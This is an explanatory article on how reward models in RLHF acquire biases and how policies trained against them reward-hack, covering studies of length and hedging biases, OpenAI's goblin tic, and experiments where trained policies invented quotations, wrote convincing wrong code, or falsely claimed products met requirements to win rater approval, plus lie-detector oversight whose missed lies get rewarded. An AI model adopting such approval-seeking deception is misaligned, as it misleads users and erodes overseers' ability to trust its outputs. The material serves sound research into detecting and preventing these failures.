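The presence of a trait had an average correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with those of a preference model, so people mildly disliked these traits, while the model tended to choose responses that had them. On jargon and vagueness, the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. People and models judged the same pairs, so this looks like model error, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that slight skews in the data became strong preferences in the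 models. Some of the gap may also arise because people could probably notice the trait more easily in the edited pairs than in the original data.

By contrast, people and the preference models both favored lists. The models scored the version with a list higher about 90% of the time, and their preferences differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs. If the lists didn't improve those answers, the preference for them was rater error.

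Retraining supports the view that the labels were a source of the bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted trait, the models' disagreement with human judgments fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose from 41% to 44% for agreement with the user. The models had already favoured answers that agreed with the user less often than people did, and the new pairs moved them further from human choices.

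### Tests of five preference models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent preference models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant. It used questions with known answers to compare the models' scores with correctness instead of human approval.

To test the effect of length, they gave each model grade-school maths problems with a correct solution of about 170 words and a wrong one of about 180. They then used a language model to pad the correct solution to nearly 480 words and compared it with the same wrong one. To test hedging, they took questions from four benchmarks and began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". To test sycophancy, they kept only questions that the preference model got right, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

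| Preference model | Chose the correct solution | Chose it after padding | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged | Agreed with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
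| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model shows the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two were similar in length, but it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. The newer models show the opposite bias, since padding a correct solution made them more likely to prefer the incorrect one.

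Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Developers of the newer models curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. In the toy example, they might add pairs in which a concise answer beats a padded one. The preference model may then learn to penalise length, and if that penalty exceeds the reward for correctness, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. This is plausible, but Fein and colleagues did not check it by training the same model with and without the curated data.

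The penalty also doesn't seem to apply everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for preference models, the four newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Longer answers may simply be better on many of those prompts. A developer might reach opposite conclusions about whether a model favours length, depending on whether they looked only at the benchmark or only at the maths problems.

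Hedging lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A preference model should score a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one, even if it reasonably prefers a plain correct answer to a hedged one. Skywork's 8B Llama model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, made the right choice on only 26.5% of the maths questions in this test. On those questions, it also preferred the plain version of a wrong answer to the hedged version more than 99% of the time. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for dropping expressions of doubt, even justified ones.

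The tests measure correctness, so they can't show whether the preference models mispredicted their raters or learned from raters who liked confidence. Either would produce the same penalty.

The order of options also mattered. Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question and moved the correct one from first place to last, without changing the answer the model had to score. On maths questions, this changed the accuracy of Skywork's 8B Llama model by 24 points, but it made no difference on another benchmark. The newer models generally favoured the option listed first, and the older one the last.

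The test for writing style is less direct. Fein and colleagues estimated how closely an answer matched a language model's style by comparing the probability that model assigned to the answer with the probabilities other language models assigned to it. Across 4,800 answers, the correlation between this measure and the score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative. Unlike the tests for length and hedging, this one did not hold the content fixed, so some of the correlation could arise because certain language models write better answers.

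### Corrections that work, and corrections that move the problem

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. A preference model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes the score. They averaged these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. With p as that direction, scaled to length one, the correction replaces h with

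h − (p · h) p

so that the last layer no longer receives any information along p.

This worked well for length and hedging. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56% to 76%, and the average hedging penalty fell to about zero. The effect of answer order shrank for some models but not for others. Removing all three biases at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the practical gain may be modest. When Fein and colleagues used the length-corrected scores to pick the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

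The same correction did not work for sycophancy. On multiple-choice maths questions, it made the Allen Institute model accept wrong suggestions 89% of the time, up from 76%. When the model had been wrong and the user was right, the model followed the user 28% of the time, down from 96%. Users are often right, so agreement with them carries useful information, and removing the direction for agreement removes that information too. Fein and colleagues argue that style is similarly entangled with content, and that no single direction can separate them.

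Removing one bias can also make another more important. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against the Skywork 8B Llama model, which has the 27-point hedging penalty, and subtracted points for every token in an answer. The strongest length penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the small model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels after training.

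Expressions of doubt add words and lower this preference model's score, so training with a length penalty discourages them in two ways. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. That fits the rise in confidence, but the penalty may also have hurt accuracy more directly, by leaving the policy fewer words to work out an answer. The policy's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the penalty a success.

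A correction can also work on average but fail among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n sampling compares. In 2025, Huang and colleagues published a method that adjusts scores for length across a whole set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found that it cut the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four newer preference models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. The linear method did better in the same tests, although it too made results worse for one of the five preference models.

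### Biases that come from before the comparisons

Comparisons leave many aspects of a preference model's score undetermined, and the language model it is built from can influence them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having ten leading preference models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

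Preference models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom". On average, the ten top-scoring replies in the Gemma group included five relationship words and no achievement words, while those in the Llama group included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words. The same difference appeared in the probabilities the original language models gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

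To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models from Gemma and Llama with identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap, but did not close the gap between either model and one trained from a third family, Qwen. Two preference models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

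Nobody can mark "love" or "freedom" as the correct answer, but when two preference models learn from the same choices and disagree, at least one must contain model error, because they can't both predict the raters perfectly. The language model that each preference model was built from seems to fill in what the comparisons leave open. Most of the evidence concerns one-word replies, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies against these scores, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot is uncertain.

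### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward error that reached the company's products. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's output asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

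With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and not to take itself too seriously. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

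OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI does not explain how it computed this reward. It was probably a learned score, since playfulness is hard to measure with a simple program, but it may not have come from a preference model trained on human comparisons.

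The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be Nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that instruction. Later training could then reinforce the habit. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for the next round of imitation training, so a tic that earns reward appears in more answers, enters the new examples and is then produced even more readily. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

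OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, about four months after it first measured the increase. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered a Nerdy personality. OpenAI employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. The company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction, which listed the banned animals, became public before OpenAI had explained it.

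The habit lasted partly because a single mention of a goblin does no harm. OpenAI calls one "little goblin" potentially charming, and a rater who saw it might reasonably agree. The problem is repetition, which neither a rater nor a preference model can detect when judging one answer at a time.

Investigators were able to trace the cause for several reasons. "Goblin" is a rare word that a program can count, so a rise was easy to measure. The rise was concentrated in one personality, which had its own reward, so there were few possible causes to check. Users and employees also found the habit funny enough to report.

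A reward that slightly favoured confident claims would have been harder to detect, because no single word marks overconfidence and developers would need to know how much confidence was justified before they could call an increase a fault. Users who receive a confident wrong answer may never realise it is wrong, so they wouldn't report it. OpenAI could still have found the bias with its method of comparing answers with and without a trait, but only after someone had thought of the trait. Fein and colleagues found the hedging penalty because they had designed a test for it. Even with a word that anyone could search for, OpenAI found the cause too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5. It has since built new tools for auditing its models' behaviour.

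## Why human raters may not notice

People noticed ChatGPT's use of "goblin" because the word is rare and funny. Most mistakes in a language model's answers are harder to notice. To find them, a rater has to know the subject or look it up, follow the argument, and check the evidence for each answer. Raters who skip some of this work may prefer a wrong answer, and a preference model that predicts their choices perfectly will also score that answer higher.

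### Where rater error comes from

The simplest cause is a lack of time. Raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes for passages that would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Many ratings get even less time. Wen and colleagues suggest that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbot answers, may spend only about a minute on each vote.

More time does not help a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each code review. They were experienced in Python, but some of the programs required specialist knowledge they didn't have.

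Raters sometimes can't see the evidence they would need to check a response. If a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, a rater who sees only the conversation can't tell whether it does. Similarly, a rater who sees a coding agent's report but not its terminal can't tell whether the agent ran all the tests, as it claims.

When an answer is hard to check, raters rely on cues such as its tone and length. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. These cues are often useful because people who know a subject usually write about it more fluently and confidently than people who don't. But a language model can learn to write fluently about things it gets wrong, and training on approval rewards it for doing so.

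Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 40% of wrong answers that offer no evidence, and 70% of wrong answers that include an invented quotation. A policy that is right half the time and invents nothing gets 60% approval. If it halves its mistakes, approval rises to 70%. If instead it is still right only half the time but adds an invented quotation to every wrong answer, approval rises to 75%.

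A preference model can learn to score answers higher for containing quotations, just as it can for length, even if it can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Training then makes quotations more likely, and if the policy can't easily find the right answers, adding quotations may be the only way left to raise the score. This doesn't require anyone to intend deception or the policy to have a model of the rater.

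### A direct test with 45 raters

To test whether human raters miss reward hacking, Wen and colleagues had people judge a policy's answers from before and after RLHF. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

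For the reading task, they trained against two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, made without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a preference model, so they used the reward based on two simple tests. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more closely than actual correctness did (0.49).

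Wen and colleagues hired 65 people and dropped 20 after a training phase, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The 35 who remained for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 for the programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Raters had three minutes per reading question or ten minutes per program, could run the programs on their own test cases, and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing which policy had produced each answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

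| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific preference model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

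Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, only on questions that both policies got wrong, so its increase can't come from a change in which questions the policy failed. In one setting, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than chance.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming, so the change was not limited to a few gullible raters. The raters also put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and on programs from the trained policy they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

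### What the misleading answers looked like

In the reading task, both the starting policy and the trained one invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. One question was about a proposal to redirect funds to open-access journals. The starting policy defended the wrong option with a loose argument about publishers' savings. The trained policy chose the same option but supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater agreed with it, citing those statistics.

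The starting policy's mistakes also tended to be easy to notice. In one case, its argument began by supporting option A and ended by supporting option B, and the rater noticed. The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were consistent. Sometimes they included real quotes from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

In programming tasks, wrong programs from the starting policy usually failed the first test a rater wrote. Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five of the rater's tests, which the policy had never seen. The trained policy's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. In one pair, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but its clear layout let the rater find the error. The trained policy's program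 passed only 26.8%, but the rater accepted it.

Wen and colleagues also noticed that raters often looked first for certain common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained policy made fewer of these mistakes, which is an improvement in itself but also removes signs that raters used to find bad programs.

### Training on correctness alone

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained policies with the same method but rewarded them only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before.

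This makes it unlikely that the training method was broken or that reinforcement learning always makes wrong answers more convincing. It also shows that approval can be a misleading measure of progress, because a developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the policies that had not become more accurate to the ones that had.

The reading result is weaker evidence about why raters erred less. The correctness reward did not depend on the argument, so it did not train these policies to persuade. Raters found their explanations unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure. The programming result is stronger evidence because the program is the whole answer. In that task, raters became both more confident and better calibrated.

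### What the preference model was shown

The study's importance depends on its claim to have used ordinary RLHF, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to build on the study, they ran its published code and found that the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

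They found two causes in the code. One was that the policy received only the first 480 or so tokens of each passage. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The other was that the preference models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

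Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general preference model. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy score rose, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

It is less clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but left the text out again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score no longer rose as accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right, but it can't fully explain the hacking. They lacked the computing budget to test the other changes separately.

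In the reading task, the preference model that supplied the training reward didn't have the passage, so it couldn't check anything against it. A human rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation. The experiment therefore mixed a large model error with the rater error it was meant to study. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards the limited information as part of the design, because real raters can't check a long text either. This is partly right, but it overstates how closely the model's limits match the raters'.

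The programming experiment's two-test reward copied the raters' habit by design, so the experiment can't show that a preference model would have learned that habit from the raters' choices. Chandna and colleagues also found that the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters struggled to read. They doubt that this accounts for most of the programming effect, but they did not rerun the experiment.

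Nobody disputes that capable people with little time accepted polished wrong answers much more often than clumsy ones, even with the passage in front of them. But it remains uncertain how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The rerun suggests that a policy can raise its score more easily by being accurate when it can learn to answer correctly and the preference model can detect correct answers. The danger of polished wrong answers is greatest when the task is too hard for the policy or the preference model has no access to the evidence. Chandna and colleagues had no human raters, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained in their version had become more convincing.

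The policies in both studies had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and current models answer questions about short passages far more reliably. A new test would need tasks hard enough that current models still make mistakes, and raters with more time and expertise.

Other experiments have found results similar to the original study's. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a shopping assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements also became more common.

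### Whether ratings express preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings express no judgement, rather than a wrong one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot, based on whatever the wording of the question brings to mind.

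To look for inconsistent ratings in RLHF data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people rate chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. Both use a scale of about 100 points, and the researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 or more. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median annotator in PRISM was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which suggests that a few fairly consistent people contributed most of the pairs.

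In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these showed no real preference, 14 showed a preference constructed on the spot, 4 came from confusion about the task, and 1 reflected a real but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

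In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a rating of 0 to the same request in different words. Across the pairs of requests with equivalent meaning, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Random inconsistency would mostly average out over many raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was partly systematic. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent, so developers can't simply screen for reliable people in advance.

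The rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity, because someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 can't be very inconsistent, even if they give the ratings little thought. The changed verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the remaining annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better preference model.

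The figures also concern ratings on a scale, whereas most preference models learn from comparisons. A person whose use of the scale drifts from day to day may still reliably pick the better of two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and worry mainly about contested matters such as harm or political neutrality. But comparisons can also be unreliable. Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that when people's stated preferences were secretly swapped, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

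When a rater has no opinion about which response is better, a random choice adds noise to the preference model's training data. If the choice depends on wording or order, the model can learn to reward that wording or order. Checking more carefully would not correct the choice, because the rater has no settled view for it to reflect.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

Many rater errors involve questions that have a correct answer. In those cases, developers can try to make checking easier, for example by having another language model point out problems.

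*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* compared how well human contractors and language models found bugs that researchers had inserted into programs. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, and an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write them both caught many more bugs than the contractors did. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people.

The count of bugs is better evidence than raters' preferences between critiques, because a critique, like an answer, can win approval by being fluent and confident. But inserted bugs may differ from the mistakes that raters tend to miss and that therefore survive training. Wen and colleagues note that few tests of AI assistance have used such subtle and misleading errors.

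*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when people receive such help. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of unaided raters, so these were the sentences where people could contribute most.

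The researchers gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Individual raters without help were right on 69.3% of the difficult sentences. Seeing the search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help made a significant difference.

The reason was that raters relied too much on the fact-checker. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they were right 84% to 86% of the time if the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help. If the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Showing raters only quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the fact-checker decided the easy cases and groups of raters with quotations decided the difficult ones.

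By the third wave of experiments, raters from the same pool had more practice and judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and its confidence, made them significantly less accurate.

An AI assistant that critiques answers for a rater can replace the rater's mistakes with its own. This is especially risky if the assistant and the policy come from similar models, because the assistant may accept the false claims the policy makes. A correct critique can also distort the rater's judgement by drawing attention to some issues over others. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) found in a feasibility study that a detailed AI critique of a paper can cover a lot of evidence while influencing which issues human supervisors consider.

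### Asking after the consequences are known

When a model recommends a television to a rater who wants 8K resolution, a critique of the recommendation can't reveal what the television will be like when it arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for feedback later, once the rater knows how the advice turned out. An immediate rating depends on the rater's expectations. The policy can raise those by exaggerating, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution.

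Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could hurt them. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what the customer would do and what would happen next. The simulation may be wrong, but as long as it predicts the outcome without relying on the assistant's claims, the assistant gains nothing by making false claims.

In one study, researchers trained shopping assistants on immediate or delayed feedback, using Llama 3.1 70B to simulate both the customer and the outcomes of the customer's decisions. With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One assistant said that two products had the 8K resolution a customer required, although none of the available products had it.

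Two hundred people then used the finished assistants in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Feedback used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Regret rate | Average value |
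|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. This is good evidence that assistants of very different quality can get similar immediate ratings, at least when the assistant can see facts that the customer can't. It is weaker evidence about RLHF with human raters, because a language model gave the feedback during training.

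Delayed feedback can also introduce errors. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have lost points for it. If training used outcomes in the same way, it could favour excessive caution. A buyer who learns only that a product is suitable may also never discover that a cheaper one was suitable too. The simulation also has to be accurate about the things that matter, which is much easier for a television's resolution than for the effects of medical or career advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would need a better simulation.

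### Lie detectors for labelling

Another option is to look inside the language model for signs that an answer is deceptive and send suspicious answers to better raters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

The detector is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of an answer. It learns from examples labelled as truthful or deceptive. During preference labelling, a cheap rater judges the answers that the detector passes, and an expensive rater who is better at recognising lies judges the ones it flags. The preference model learns from their choices, and the policy trains against it as usual.

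Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated the raters instead of using people. They assigned fixed scores of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to a truthful answer, and −1 to a lie that it caught. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores mean that a missed lie is preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time, and a caught lie 12% of the time.

On these numbers, a mediocre detector may not be enough. If it catches 60% of lies, lies beat the truth only 36% of the time overall, but the ones it misses win 73% of the time. If a preference model can learn what distinguishes the missed lies, training will favour them.

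With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, were undetected lies after training, compared with 14% for the largest. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning began. When the detector was weaker, larger preference models were, if anything, better at learning to favour the lies it missed.

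The main new error is that the detector flags truthful answers as lies. It flagged few truthful answers when it was trained on the same kind of data it checked. When it was trained on other models' answers and then checked the policy's own, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model at the strictest settings. Detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models while catching 90% of lies.

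In the experiments, every comparison had one truthful and one deceptive answer. Lies would be rarer in ordinary data, so false alarms would matter more. If 50 of 1,000 answers were lies, a detector with those error rates would flag 45 lies and about 285 truthful answers, and the expensive raters would spend most of their time checking truthful answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version without expensive raters, which gives a low score to every answer the detector flags. It reduced deception about as well, even when the detector raised many false alarms. But they did not measure what else the policy lost when training penalised so many truthful answers.

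A new spurious feature emerged in this training too. In nearly every answer, the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately" and then said it had to inform or disclose something. Many of these answers were true, but the model seems to have learned that answers that sound like confessions earn a high score whatever their content.

A lie detector also can't catch a mistake if the policy's activations don't represent it as false. The invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' study may have been mistakes of this kind, since a similar probe did little better than chance on their trained policy. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' data, by contrast, the truth was always in the prompt, and the deceptive answers concealed or contradicted it.

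## Why the usual checks during training and before release can miss it

Developers do not rely only on a rater's verdict on a single answer. They watch the proxy score during training, test the preference model on comparisons it has not seen, ask a second model for its opinion, collect new human labels, and try the finished policy on some users. The argument that reward hacking can get past all of these checks has five premises:

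1. The proxy score rises when training exploits the preference model, just as it does when answers improve.
2. Developers measure the preference model's accuracy on earlier answers, not on those the new policy gives.
3. A second preference model or an AI judge may make the same mistakes.
4. New human labels can expose model error but may repeat rater error.
5. Averages can hide rare faults.

If all five hold for the same fault, a policy can pass every check and still be worse than the one it replaces.

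### A rising score

In best-of-n sampling, the highest proxy score would rise as n grows even if the score had nothing to do with quality. Suppose each score is just a random number from a normal distribution. On average, the highest of 4 scores will be 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 16 will be 1.8 above, and the highest of 64 will be 2.3 above, so a chart of these scores would look like steady progress.

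Wu came close to this case in an experiment with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, trained proxy preference models on the result, and used them for best-of-n sampling on 200 prompts. A model trained on the original labels served as the gold model. With half the labels swapped, the data no longer showed which answers people preferred. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 64 then gave no higher gold score than picking one at random, even though the proxy score still rose with every increase in n.

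Real preference models are much better than that, so a rising score is some evidence of progress, especially early in training. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, nothing in the proxy score's curve marked where the gold score peaked.

### Accuracy on earlier answers

Before using a preference model, developers usually test it on comparisons held out from its training, measuring how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this test uses a fixed set of answers, whereas training scores only answers from the current policy. If the two sets of answers differ a lot, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

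*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a learned reward's expected error is low enough, optimising it is guaranteed to produce a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward can have that error and still lead to a bad policy. Penalties for moving away from the starting policy, such as the one in RLHF, do not remove the problem.

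For example, suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers contains a phrase that makes the preference model overrate it by 1.2 points, and all the other answers correctly get the same score. A test set of 5,000 comparisons will contain about one answer with the phrase, so the flaw will lower measured accuracy by at most about 0.02 percentage points. But even with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^12, or about 160,000, so about 94% of the trained policy's answers will contain the phrase.

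Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A preference model that wrongly puts one answer ahead by 0.1 points loses as much accuracy as one that puts it ahead by 10, although the second mistake affects training far more. Razin and colleagues show that even with a perfectly accurate preference model, training will be very slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores may improve the policy faster. Their lower bound on the training time grows tenfold when the variance of the scores falls by a factor of 1,000.

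Wu's experiment shows that accuracy can be a poor indicator of damaged labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two preference models by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

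Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, the score gap that fits their choices is 1.39. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins only 62% of the time and the gap falls to 0.49. But A still scores higher, so an accuracy test counts the pair as correct.

A smaller gap between scores does not necessarily make the policy worse. The solution to the RLHF objective depends on the scores divided by β, so if every gap halves, halving β restores the original policy. The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the preference model reversed its ranking of about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals may reflect ordinary variation between training runs, but nearly all of them cancel out in the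 accuracy figure.

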